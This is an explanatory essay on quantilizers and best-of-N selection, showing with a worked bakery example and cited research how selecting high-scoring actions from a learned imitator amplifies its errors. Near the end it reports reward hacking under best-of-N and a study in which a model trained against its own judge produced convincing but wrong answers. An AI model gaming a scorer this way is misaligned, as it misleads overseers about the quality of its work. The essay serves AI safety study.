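# How selecting high-scoring actions from a learned imitator brings out the imitator's mistakes

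## What does it mean to select from a learned imitator?

A quantilizer is a rule for choosing actions that lies between copying a person and maximising a score. It ranks the actions a trusted person might take by their score, keeps the best few per cent, and picks one at random. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on the safety of advanced AI. Taylor worried that a score rarely covers everything people care about, so an agent that maximises the score may wreck whatever it leaves out. MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, *New paper*, gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

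The theory assumes that the agent can sample the person's own choices without limit. A person can't give ten thousand answers to one question, so in practice engineers train a model to imitate the person and sample from the model instead. The model makes mistakes, and some of them score well. An example small enough to work by hand can help show what selection does with those mistakes.

### A bakery, an adviser and an assistant

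A bakery owner wants a business plan for next year. She has a human adviser she trusts and an AI assistant that could write the plan in seconds. Here, an action is a complete plan. If the owner could ask the adviser afresh a thousand times, he would write mostly cautious plans and a few bold ones. The *human distribution*, γ, gives the probability that he would write each plan.

The assistant ranks plans by projected profit, which is the *proxy utility*, U, a score that leaves out some of what the owner cares about. The *hidden cost*, c, is zero or more and measures the harm that U leaves out, such as exhausted staff or creditors who are never repaid. This example is simplified to five plans, with profit and hidden cost both in thousands of pounds.

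| Plan | Adviser's probability (γ) | Projected profit (U) | Hidden cost (c) | Probability under a 0.1-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the shop as it is | 50% | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Add a lunch menu | 30% | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Supply local cafés | 15% | 80 | 2 | 50% |
| Bake through the night with the same staff | 4% | 120 | 10 | 40% |
| Lease five more shops on borrowed money | 1% | 150 | 100 | 10% |

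The adviser's plans average a projected profit of 56.3 and a hidden cost of 1.7. A maximiser would lease the five shops every time, for a profit of 150 and a hidden cost of 100.

A *quantilizer* draws at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, ranked by proxy utility. With q = 0.1 and the adviser as the base, the assistant works down from the most profitable plan until it has covered 10% of the adviser's probability, rather than 10% of the list of plans. The five shops take up 1% and the night baking 4%, which leaves room for 5 of the cafés' 15 percentage points. Dividing each share by 0.1 makes them sum to one again and gives the last column. The average projected profit is now 103 and the average hidden cost 15. The owner therefore gets nearly twice the adviser's profit at about nine times his hidden cost. That may or may not be a good bargain, but the hidden cost is far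 below 100.

When the fraction q is 1, the assistant copies the adviser. As q shrinks towards zero, the assistant comes to pick the highest-scoring plan that the adviser might conceivably write. *Selection strength* is 1/q, so it increases as q shrinks.

### The 1/q bound

The case for quantilizers rests on a short proof. Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer picks action a.

1. An action inside the top fraction has Q(a) = γ(a)/q, an action on its edge has less, and an action outside has zero. So Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action.
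2. Hidden cost is never negative, so multiplying both sides by it keeps the inequality: Q(a)c(a) ≤ γ(a)c(a)/q.
3. Adding up over all actions, the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution.

For q = 0.1 the limit is ten times the adviser's average, or 17, and the true figure of 15 is just under it. For q = 0.01 the limit is a hundred times the average, or 170. The assistant then leases the five shops every time, at a cost of 100. In this tiny example, selection this strong is already maximising, although the bound still holds.

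Nobody needs to know what the hidden cost is, or list the ways a plan might go wrong, as long as the adviser's plans seldom go badly wrong. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely to be safe, even if nobody has inspected the apples.

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer is optimal when the owner knows only that the hidden cost is never negative and wants a guarantee that, whatever that cost turns out to be, the assistant's average will be at most 1/q times the adviser's. No rule that meets this guarantee has a higher expected proxy utility. If a rule makes some plan more than 1/q times as likely as the adviser does, it violates the guarantee when the hidden cost falls entirely on that plan. Each plan a can therefore have a probability of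 at most γ(a)/q. Expected proxy utility is highest when plans receive their maximum probability in order from the top of the ranking down, until the total reaches 1, which is how the quantilizer assigns them.

The ceiling on a plan's probability is zero if the adviser would never write that plan. Carey (2019) restates Taylor's results in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* and makes explicit that if a rule gives any probability to an action outside the human's repertoire, there is no limit to how bad its guaranteed performance can be. This is because the adviser's good record is no evidence about plans he never tries.

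The bound also requires the hidden part of a plan's value to be only harm. If a plan can also have hidden benefits, the adviser's record may look harmless because large harms and large benefits cancel out, and selection could keep the harms while losing the benefits. Carey found that a weaker bound still holds if the hidden benefits have an upper limit, but that only plain imitation keeps any guarantee when hidden effects are unlimited in both directions. Repeated decisions are also a problem, as MIRI acknowledged. If the assistant makes two decisions in a row and quantilizes each at q = 0.1, a particular pair of choices can become 100 times as likely as under the adviser.

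### Training the imitator

*Embedded Agency* then raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. The usual source today is machine learning. The owner trains a model on plans the adviser has written. This model is the *imitator*, γ̂ (gamma-hat), which assigns its own probability to every possible plan and can produce as many drafts as she wants.

The standard method is *behaviour cloning*, which trains the imitator to predict what the human did in a given situation. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the most basic and widely used algorithm in imitation learning, and notes that training language models to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) is a special case. Given the owner's request and the plan so far, the imitator assigns a probability to each possible next token.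 The probability of a whole plan is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens.

Training minimises the *log-loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the human wrote. If the model gave a token a probability of one half, the loss on that token is 0.69. At one in a hundred it is 4.6, and at zero it is infinite. Minimising the total loss over all the demonstrations is the same as maximum likelihood estimation, which means choosing the available model that makes the demonstrations most probable. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) uses this equivalence to carry over the standard guarantee that, with enough demonstrations, the imitator's distribution converges on the expert's, provided the expert's true behaviour is among the available models.

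The loss has terms only for the plans that the adviser wrote. If the imitator gives some probability to a plan he never wrote, the loss goes up only because that leaves less probability for the plans he did write.

KL divergence makes this lopsidedness exact. It measures, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), how far one probability distribution departs from another, and it depends on their order:

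- KL(γ‖γ̂) is the average of ln[γ(a)/γ̂(a)] over plans drawn from the human.
- KL(γ̂‖γ) is the average of ln[γ̂(a)/γ(a)] over plans drawn from the imitator.

One can read either divergence as an expected amount of evidence. If the plans come from the first distribution, and an observer is trying to tell which of the two produced them, the divergence is the average amount of evidence that a plan provides for the first distribution.

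KL(γ‖γ̂) is also the amount by which the imitator's expected log-loss exceeds that of a perfect copy, so behaviour cloning directly reduces it. Behaviour cloning doesn't directly reduce KL(γ̂‖γ). Suppose the imitator copies the adviser faithfully 99% of the time, and in the remaining 1% writes a sixth plan, which is to sell thousands of prepaid bread subscriptions, far more than the ovens can fill. The adviser knows the ovens and would never write this. It is a *non-human action*, one that the imitator sometimes produces and the human never, or almost never, would. KL(γ‖γ̂) is then ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats, which most engineers would consider an excellent result, but KL(γ̂‖γ) is infinite because the adviser never writes the sixth plan.

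In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) use much the same construction to show that the KL divergence can be arbitrarily small in one direction and infinite in the other. They study a method closely related to quantilization, in which an agent learns to maximise a reward but is penalised for straying from an imitator. They write that a small KL(γ‖γ̂) is typically all one can expect when a model has learned to imitate a trusted human.

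### Best-of-N

A quantilizer seems slightly more practical to build than LessWrong's topic page *Quantilization* suggests. The page, from a forum where much of this discussion took place, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a buildable design, but an engineer with an imitator can draw a large batch of plans, score them all, and pick at random from the best tenth. A simpler method, *best-of-N*, draws N candidates and keeps the one that scores highest. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes it as widely used for language models, usually with a second model trained on people's preferences as the scorer.

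A bound of the same form holds for best-of-N, with N in place of 1/q. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact distribution of best-of-N when no two answers tie. Let F be the probability that a single draw from the base scores no higher than a given plan, and F⁻ the probability that it scores strictly lower. The plan's probability is F − F⁻ under the base and Fᴺ − (F⁻)ᴺ under best-of-N. The slope of xᴺ is at most N between 0 and 1, so the second difference is at most N times the first. Best-of-N therefore makes no plan more than N times as likely, and by steps 2 and 3 of the proof above, the expected hidden cost is at most N times the base's.

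A 0.1-quantilizer makes everything in the top tenth exactly ten times likelier and drops the rest, whereas best-of-N favors actions gradually more as their scores rise. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) derives the best-of-N multiplier for finely graded scores as N·Pᴺ⁻¹, where P is the share of the base that scores lower. With N = 10, the multiplier is about 9.1 at the 99th percentile, 6.3 at the 95th and 0.02 at the median. If the owner could take the best of ten plans from the adviser himself, her average profit would be about 97 and her average hidden cost 13.6, against 103 and 15 for the quantilizer.

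Best-of-N also stays fairly close to its base in KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues showed that the divergence from the base is at most log N − (N−1)/N, a formula that many papers had treated as exact. This upper bound is 1.4 nats for N = 10 and 3.6 for N = 100, and it is sometimes very loose. For a base with two equally likely answers, the true value never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large N is. These figures measure distance only from the model that supplied the candidates. KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so an assistant can be close to its imitator, and the imitator close to the adviser in the direction that training controls, while the assistant is infinitely far from the adviser.

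When N is large, the winner may be a candidate whose quality the scorer has overrated. Sriraman and Block study this problem, usually called reward hacking, which comes from a fault in the score. The proxy utility in the bakery example is also faulty, because it omits the hidden cost. The 1/q bound was designed to limit the harm from that kind of fault, but not from errors in the base distribution.

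### Putting the imitator in the adviser's place

The three-line proof still works if we replace γ with γ̂. Selection makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the imitator, so the expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times the *imitator's* average. But the owner's confidence came from the adviser's record, and this bound no longer includes the adviser's average.

Suppose the bakery's subscription plan has a projected profit of 300, because the spreadsheet counts the deposits as income, and a hidden cost of 1,000 in refunds and lawsuits. The imitator's average hidden cost is then 0.99 × 1.7 + 0.01 × 1,000, or about 11.7, against 1.7 for the adviser, even though the imitator is within 0.01 nats of the adviser on the measure used to train it. At q = 0.1 the limit rises from 17 to 117, and the actual average is about 115 because the bad plan ranks first.

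The problem would be worse with a very predictable adviser. If he wrote the same plan 999 times in 1,000, the quantilizer would have almost nothing to choose between with a faithful imitator, and most of the variety in an unfaithful imitator's plans would come from its errors.

In 2019, Carey reported tests of quantilizers on three simulated control tasks and games. Before presenting the results, Carey listed two sources of error that might undermine the theoretical guarantees: the trained quantilizer only approximates the distribution to which the theorem applies, and it learns from samples of human behaviour without access to the base distribution itself.

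## When does selection favour the imitator's errors?

In the bakery example, the plan to sell prepaid bread subscriptions made up 1% of the imitator's drafts but 10% of what a 0.1-quantilizer picked, because it had the highest projected profit. If its projected profit had been 10, the quantilizer would never have picked it. Selection can therefore multiply an error or remove it, depending on where it ranks. Algebra makes this exact, and it is easiest to follow with q fixed at 0.1.

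### A mixture of human and non-human actions

Suppose the imitator copies the human faithfully most of the time and goes wrong the rest of the time:

γ̂ = (1 − ε)γ + εη

Here η is a probability distribution over non-human actions, and the *error mass* ε is the total probability the imitator assigns to those actions.

The error mass is unlikely to be zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that the usual training objective leads to a model that generates errors, even if the training data contain none. The proof treats the language model as a classifier that separates valid statements from errors, and links the model's rate of generating errors to the classifier's error rate. A few models avoid this, such as one that always answers "I don't know". The error rate can be high for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once,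 we should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Cohen and colleagues give another reason, which applies to an imitator that follows Bayes' rule. In an unfamiliar situation, it must assign some probability to actions the human would never take, because it has too little data to rule them out. An agent that optimises a reward can then exploit that probability.

Let h be the chance that a non-human action drawn from η scores in the imitator's top fraction q.

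1. Out of all the imitator's draws, a fraction εh are non-human and score in the top fraction.
2. The quantilizer keeps a fraction q of all draws.
3. Non-human actions therefore make up εh/q of what it selects.

The errors' share was ε before selection, so selection multiplies it by h/q. Selection favours the errors when h is greater than q, meaning an error is more likely than an average draw to reach the top tenth. This can happen even if most errors are useless. If 80% of the imitator's errors are gibberish that scores at the bottom and the other 20% reach the top tenth, the errors' share doubles.

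If errors are unrelated to proxy utility, a tenth of them land in the top tenth, so their share stays at ε and selection alone does no extra harm. If every error scores in the top tenth, h is 1 and their share rises tenfold, to ε/q. This assumes that ε is at most 10%, since above that errors could fill the whole selection. If h is zero, selection helps, because the quantilizer filters out every error. People hope for this when they ask a language model for ten answers and keep the best.

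Best-of-N behaves in much the same way. With ten candidates and an error mass of 1%, it selects an error 1% of the time if errors are unrelated to the score. If errors always outscore human actions, it selects an error whenever the candidates include one, which happens 9.6% of the time.

### What this does to the hidden cost

Suppose the error mass is 1%, the human's actions have an average hidden cost of 0.01, and every non-human action has a hidden cost of 100. Someone who trusted the human's record and applied the 1/q bound would expect a hidden cost of at most 0.1. The table shows the actual figures, assuming the hidden cost of human actions is unrelated to their score.

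| Errors that score in the top tenth (h) | Errors among selected actions (εh/q) | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 1% | 1.01 |
| 50% | 5% | 5.01 |
| All | 10% | 10.01 |

When errors are unrelated to the score, the expected hidden cost is 1.01, already ten times the guaranteed limit. Selection doesn't cause this excess, because a single random draw from the imitator would have the same expected cost. When all the errors score highly, selection increases the hidden cost by another factor of ten.

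The bound computed from the imitator's own average, 10.1, holds in every row, but the human's record doesn't show how often the imitator makes mistakes or how bad the results are.

The original promise still holds for the human component of the mixture, (1 − ε)γ, which can never contribute more than 0.1 to the expected hidden cost, however the scores fall. Anything above that comes from errors. For the errors to contribute no more than 0.1 as well, the error mass would have to be at most one in a thousand if errors are unrelated to the score, and one in ten thousand if they all score highly. To be 95% confident that the imitator makes errors in no more than one in ten thousand drafts, someone would have to read about 30,000 drafts, recognise any error on sight, and find none.

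### Actions that the human takes, but less often

The mixture is a simplification, because a real imitator also gets the frequencies of ordinary human actions wrong. For any action the human sometimes takes, the *overstatement ratio*, r = γ̂/γ, measures this error as the imitator's probability of the action divided by the human's. The imitator overstates the action when r is above 1.

Suppose the bakery's imitator writes only the adviser's five plans, but proposes the five new shops 3% of the time instead of 1%, and the café plan 13% instead of 15%.

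| Plan, from lowest to highest score | Adviser (γ) | Imitator (γ̂) | Overstatement ratio (r) | Probability under a 0.1-quantilizer of the imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the shop as it is | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| Add a lunch menu | 30% | 30% | 1 | 0 |
| Supply local cafés | 15% | 13% | 0.87 | 30% |
| Bake through the night | 4% | 4% | 1 | 40% |
| Lease five more shops | 1% | 3% | 3 | 30% |

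KL(γ‖γ̂) is again only about 0.01 nats, but the quantilizer's average hidden cost is now 34.6. It was 15 with the adviser himself as the base, and the upper bound implied by his record was 17. With the imitator as the base, the hidden cost exceeds that bound even though the imitator proposes nothing that the adviser wouldn't.

The quantilizer can make a plan 1/q times as likely as it is under the imitator. If the imitator overstates the plan's probability by a factor of r, the quantilizer can make it r/q times as likely as it is under the adviser. The five-shop plan is 30 times as likely as it should be, because selection multiplies its probability by ten and the imitator's overstatement multiplies it by three. If the imitator had instead put the two misplaced percentage points on keeping the shop as it is, the quantilizer would have made the same choices as with the adviser, at a cost of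 15.

We can write a formula for how much selection raises the average overstatement ratio. Let s(a) be the fraction of action a's probability that the quantilizer keeps. It is 1 for actions entirely inside the top tenth, 0 for actions entirely below it, and between 0 and 1 for an action that straddles the cutoff (3/13 for the café plan).

1. The quantilizer picks action a with probability γ̂(a)s(a)/q, so the mean of r among selected actions is the imitator's average of r × s, divided by q.
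2. By the definition of covariance, the average of r × s is the average of r times the average of s, plus Cov(r, s).
3. The average of s is q, because the quantilizer keeps a fraction q of all draws.

Putting these together:

mean of r among selected actions = mean of r under γ̂ + Cov(r, s)/q

In the bakery example, the mean under the imitator is 1.04 and the covariance is 0.052. Dividing the covariance by the selected fraction, 0.1, gives 0.52, so the mean among selected plans is 1.04 + 0.52 = 1.56. The covariance is positive when overstated actions are more likely than others to reach the top tenth, and negative when they are less likely.

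The mean under γ̂ is more than 1 before any selection takes place. If the *human* supplies the actions, the mean of r is exactly 1, because multiplying each γ(a) by γ̂(a)/γ(a) and adding up gives the sum of the imitator's probabilities. But if the imitator supplies them, overstated actions turn up more often than they should, and these are the actions with high values of r. In the same way, the average student sits in a class that is larger than the average class. The imitator's mean is in fact 1 plus the variance of r under the human distribution, so it equals 1 only if the copy is perfect. (All this requires the human to have some chance of taking every action that the imitator might take. A single non-human action makes r infinite, and one has to go back to the mixture.)

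Biologists know this identity as part of Price's equation. Gardner (2020) derives it in *Price's equation made clear* for any population in which some members leave more descendants than others. Selection changes the average of a trait by the covariance between that trait and fitness, where fitness is a lineage's new share of the population divided by its old share. For a quantilizer, the trait is r and the fitness of an action is s/q. Gardner stresses that the equation follows from definitions and predicts nothing by itself. Whether the covariance is positive for a given imitator and score is an empirical question.

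The covariance can also be positive without overstatement causing high scores. Hajduk, Walling and colleagues (2020), in *The 'algebra of evolution'*, applied the identity to 26 breeding seasons of superb fairy-wrens in Canberra. Heavier nestlings were more likely to survive the four weeks after leaving the nest, but they found no evidence that genes for higher mass also improved survival. Mass and survival rose and fell together within and between years, which suggests that something else affected both. Similarly, an unfamiliar situation might make an imitator less accurate and also offer unusually high scores. Selection would then raise the average overstatement even though the errors and the high scores didn't cause each other.

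### Imitator error and proxy error

Two kinds of error can make selection go wrong. *Imitator error* is the gap between the imitator's probabilities and the human's. *Proxy error* is the gap between the score and what people care about, and it includes the hidden cost.

Both faults are needed to break the 1/q guarantee, which fails when the imitator overstates the probability of an action that both scores highly and has a hidden cost. If the imitator is accurate, Taylor's bound holds even if the score is incomplete. If the score leaves nothing out, every action has a hidden cost of zero, and a strange plan that scores highly is a good plan that nobody had thought of.

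A bad plan's high score may be accurate. MIRI gave the example of an AI system that reduces cancer rates by increasing the rate of some other terminal illness. Cancer rates would fall, so a more careful forecast of them would leave the plan at the top of the ranking. A quantilizer avoids the plan only because it is very unlikely under the base distribution. If the base distribution is an imitator that proposes the plan once in a hundred drafts, the plan is no longer unlikely enough for the quantilizer to avoid it. The bakery's subscription plan differs because fixing the spreadsheet would lower its rank.

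Much of the theory of best-of-N deals with proxy error alone. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) take the base model as given and assume that all the error lies in the reward model, a learned scorer that approximates the true quality of an answer. They prove that best-of-N gets worse once N passes a critical point. In their tests on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, while the reward model's scores for the answers kept rising. Their framework does not include a trusted human whom the base model could misrepresent.

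The mathematics is still similar. Huang and colleagues measure how well the base model covers a better policy. They draw answers from the better policy and average the ratio of its probability for each answer to the base model's. With the imitator as the better policy and the human as the base model, this average is the mean of r under γ̂. The εh/q calculation also has a counterpart for proxy error. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent that chooses at random among states with a high observed reward, some of which is false. If the states with false rewards have no true reward, the agent's guaranteed true reward falls in proportion to their share of the high-reward states.

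The two faults look alike from outside, so a fall in true quality under selection isn't enough to tell which one is responsible. One test would be to use the same score to select among candidates written by people. If true quality no longer falls, the imitator is probably at fault.

### When the imitator understates good actions

An imitator can also propose good human actions too rarely. Suppose the adviser writes an excellent, top-ranked plan one time in ten. A 0.1-quantilizer of the adviser would pick it every time. If the imitator writes that plan only one time in a thousand, a 0.1-quantilizer of the imitator would pick it 1% of the time and worse plans the rest of the time. The forum post *renyi divergence as a secondary objective* gives a starker example, in which a human and an AI can both solve Sudoku puzzles but the AI can't use the human's method. A model trained to imitate how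 the human fills in the grid would usually fail, so a quantilizer based on it would rarely find a solution.

Understating the probability of the adviser's plans mostly hurts performance, whereas overstatement can compromise safety. Training also guards against understatement better, because the log-loss penalises it directly. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the success of best-of-N depends largely on how often a response drawn from the true distribution is at least N times less likely under the model. It also shows that this frequency is at most KL(γ‖γ̂) divided by ln(N/e). So if the divergence is 0.01 nats, the imitator can understate the probability by a factor of 100 or more for at most about 0.3% of the plans the adviser writes.

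A divergence of 0.01 nats also limits the error mass to about 1%. But it doesn't limit the factor by which the imitator can overstate a rare action's probability, and in the table above, an error mass of 1% was enough to produce a hidden cost of 10. One could instead build an imitator that tends to understate probabilities. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) describes one that causes no event that the human would never cause, though it may fail to cause some that the human would.

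## Why do high-scoring actions tend to lie where the imitator is least accurate?

The covariance formula doesn't determine whether an imitator's errors tend to score well, so any reason to expect this has to come from how imitators learn and what it takes to get a high score. A full explanation has to show both where the errors come from and why they are linked to high scores. Most of the arguments below show only one of these.

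### Log-loss makes inventing actions cheap

Suppose a human takes some action 1% of the time and the imitator gives it a probability of one in a million, with the difference shared among the human's other actions. The imitator's expected log-loss rises by about 0.08 nats. Giving 1% of its probability to non-human actions, as in the bread-subscription example, adds only −ln(1 − 0.01), or about 0.01 nats. Underestimating the human action therefore raises the loss about eight times as much, and the increase grows without limit as the probability given to that action approaches zero. When it's unclear whether the human would ever take an action, the imitator minimizes its expected loss by giving that action a little probability.

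In *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) applied this idea to language models by treating a model's next-word distribution as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform one. The nearly uniform part gives every word in the vocabulary a little probability, which protects the model against a huge loss when an unexpected word turns up. They called the mixture an idealised assumption and used it to justify truncated sampling, which discards a model's least likely words.

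Later researchers measured the error mass in cases where fixed rules determine which strings are impossible. Most language models read text that a fixed procedure has split into tokens, so each text has exactly one correct split. A model can still write "the" as "th" followed by "e", although no training text contains that split. In *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved that removing the impossible strings reduces a model's KL divergence by exactly −log Z, where Z is the probability the model gave to the possible ones. This is the earlier −ln(1 − ε) formula with Z = 1 − ε.

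For three Llama models, the improvement was between 0.8 and 1.5 bits per string. This implies that 43% to 65% of the strings in an unfiltered sample contain a split that never occurs in training, yet removing them all would lower the log-loss by less than 1%. These errors are harmless because the text reads the same either way, but they show how weakly training penalizes an error that affects about half of a model's output.

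Such errors can build up from very small ones at each step. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) found that blocking impossible next tokens lowered the loss by only 0.0003 nats per byte in a small language model and 0.0002 in a larger one. Over a thousand bytes, the small model would still have roughly a one in four chance of producing at least one impossible token.

Chess provides a similar example. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained an imitator called Allie on 91 million online games, and it gave illegal moves a total probability of 0.2%. At that rate, sampling 40 moves from Allie would give an 8% chance of at least one illegal move.

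All this explains why imitators make errors, but not why those errors would score well. If Hewitt and colleagues are right that the extra probability is nearly uniform, most errors are random words, which few scoring functions would rank highly.

In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) studied where the extra probability goes. They trained a language model on 1.5 million sentences and used it in place of the human, so that they could calculate the true probability of any sentence. They then trained new models on its output. The new models underestimated the probability of genuine sentences, especially rare ones, and overestimated the probability of sentences that the researchers had scrambled by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. More training data reduced the underestimation but didn't eliminate it. This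 is good evidence that imitators overestimate the probability of things the original would hardly ever produce, although the examples here were mostly garbled.

### Rare actions leave few examples

If a human never took an action in n demonstrations of the same situation, its true probability could still be as high as about 3/n, because an action with that probability has a 5% chance of never appearing. After a thousand demonstrations, an unseen action might be something the human does three times in a thousand or something the human would never do, and we can't tell which from the data. In practice, most situations never repeat exactly, so the imitator has to generalise from similar ones.

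The imitator also gets the frequencies of rare actions wrong. Suppose it copies the frequencies in a thousand demonstrations. An action that the human takes half the time will appear about 500 times, give or take 16, so its overstatement ratio will be close to 1. An action that the human takes one time in a thousand has a 26% chance of appearing at least twice, in which case the imitator overstates its frequency by a factor of two or more. The same action has a 37% chance of never appearing. Chen and colleagues use a similar case to show that maximum likelihood can give a probability of zero to an action that the human sometimes takes.

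Recent models show the same weakness. *When Graph Language Models Go Beyond Memorization* (2026) tested language models that generate graphs, which are networks of points and links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. The models underestimated the probability of rare patterns by 13% to 22%, and of more common ones by less than 1%. They also ranked rare patterns by frequency less accurately. In one dataset, the correlation between the models' ranking and the true ranking was 0.91 for common patterns and 0.42 for rare ones.

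Scarcity does link high scores to inaccuracy, because stricter selection favours actions with fewer examples. The highest-scoring thousandth of a human's behaviour contributes, on average, one of every thousand demonstrations. An imitator trained on a thousand demonstrations has therefore seen about one example comparable to the actions a 0.001-quantilizer chooses among. It overstates some of these actions and understates others, but the overstated ones are selected more often, so the average overstatement ratio rises. This argument may fail if the imitator can learn from the other 999 demonstrations what the best one would look like.

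More data fills in the rare cases slowly. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, consider items whose probabilities follow a power law, where the i-th most common item has probability proportional to 1/i^α. After m examples, the total frequency of items seen exactly once shrinks in proportion to m^(1/α − 1). Ten times as much data cuts this frequency by roughly half for computer code, where they measured α at about 1.5, but by only about a fifth for stories, where α is about 1.1.

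### Bad actions far outnumber human ones

Even the short text "Hello, world" can be split into tokens in hundreds of ways, only one of which is correct. Vieira and colleagues note that the share of token strings that are correct shrinks exponentially with length. Similarly, most of the business plans that could be written are probably ones that no competent adviser would propose. If scores vary at all among those plans, some will probably score higher than anything he has written.

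This is a serious problem for an optimizer that searches every possible plan, but it matters less to a quantilizer, which samples plans in proportion to their probability. Suppose a million bad plans share an error mass of 1% equally, and one in ten thousand of them scores in the imitator's top tenth. A full search could find all hundred of these. A 0.1-quantilizer would make errors a thousand times rarer than sampling from the imitator directly, because h, the share of the error mass in the top tenth, is 0.0001, while q is 0.1. Having many bad plans makes it likely that h is above zero, but not that it exceeds q, which it would have to do for the quantilizer to make errors more common.

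### Very high scores are rarely human

At the very top of the range, high-scoring plans are errors almost by definition. If the human adviser's plans never project a profit above 150, any plan that projects 300 is not one the adviser would produce. Just below 150, the adviser's plans are scarce, so even a few errors can make up a large share of the plans in that range.

This can happen even when errors score lower on average, as long as their scores vary more. Suppose 1% of the imitator's actions are non-human, and scores for both human and non-human actions follow a bell curve. Human actions average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, while non-human actions average 80 with a standard deviation of 30. Non-human actions then make up about 1.4% of the imitator's top-scoring tenth, barely above their original share, but about 40% of its top thousandth.

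This argument depends on the scores of the imitator's errors having a longer upper tail than the scores of the human's actions. If the two spreads were swapped, the result would reverse. The assumption seems plausible when the human is competent and has the same goal each time, because competence keeps the human's scores within a narrow range. It seems less plausible when the human sometimes has brilliant ideas and the imitator's errors are all bad in the same way.

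### Imitators can be weaker than the people they copy

In the Sudoku example, the imitator can't follow the human's method, so it rarely fills in the grid correctly. Other grids that score well then take the top of the ranking. For instance, if the score checks only for repeated digits in rows, columns and boxes, a grid that overwrites a printed clue could get full marks. A person would hardly ever do that, but the imitator's attempts may include nothing better.

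Chess imitators fall short in this way. Allie performed at a rating of 2136 when it played people rated about 2500, and Zhang and colleagues report that imitators lose pieces in ways that strong players don't. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in Go, where imitators of masters had reached only the middle of the expert range.

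Jacob and colleagues selected among such imitators' moves by combining the imitators with a search that looks several moves ahead and estimates who is winning. One setting controls how far those estimates can override the imitator. The table shows how often the top choice matched the move a person actually made.

| Players | Imitator alone | With the best amount of search | With the strongest search tested |
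|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

Mild selection made the imitators play more like people, and with some settings an imitator with selection also won over 90% of games against the imitator alone. Many of the imitator's errors were evidently blunders, which the search scored badly and removed. This is the opposite of the Sudoku case. A strong player's best moves are among the highest-scoring ones, and the imitator still proposes them often enough for selection to find them.

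Stronger selection made the moves less human than the imitator's own. Some of that difference probably comes from good moves that players at that level would miss, so it doesn't prove that the search was exploiting errors. But it shows that as selection gets stronger, it can go from correcting an imitator's mistakes to choosing moves the human wouldn't make.

How far the imitator falls short also depends on whom it copies. *Matilda* (2026) found that adding search to a Go imitator improved its predictions of professionals' moves but made almost no difference for amateurs. Better imitators may remove much of this shortfall. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that Maia-3, a newer chess imitator, predicts strong players' moves better than earlier systems that used search, with its largest gains at the highest skill levels.

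### The scorer may have the same blind spots

The bakery adviser's plans never discuss what would happen if orders exceeded the ovens' capacity, because he never proposes selling that much. An imitator trained on his plans may not learn the limit, and so it proposes the prepaid subscriptions. A scorer trained on the same plans may not learn the limit either, in which case it won't mark the subscriptions down for exceeding it.

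The best evidence for this comes from language models that check answers. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six models questions about medical images, then had each model judge wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. Even after the researchers allowed for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. A judge that would accept another model's error half the time would accept its own 70% to 90% of the time. Asking the model to solve the problem again without seeing its first answer didn't help much, since it repeated the same error in 79% of cases.

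*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models and measured the gain from keeping only the answers that a checker accepts. The gain is the proportion of accepted answers that are correct minus the proportion of all answers that are correct. It was smaller when the solver and the checker were more alike, and models gained little from checking their own work. A gain near zero means that errors are about as common after selection as before, so shared blind spots mostly stopped the filter from working but didn't make it favour errors.

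*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a small language model to write answers that the same model, acting as judge, would accept. The judge accepted more answers, but accuracy stayed flat. The new errors were neatly written answers with wrong arithmetic, and judges from other model families also accepted them more often. Rewarding correct answers instead raised accuracy. Training can exploit a judge's weaknesses much more than choosing among a few drafts can, so the effect here is probably a rough upper limit for a quantilizer.

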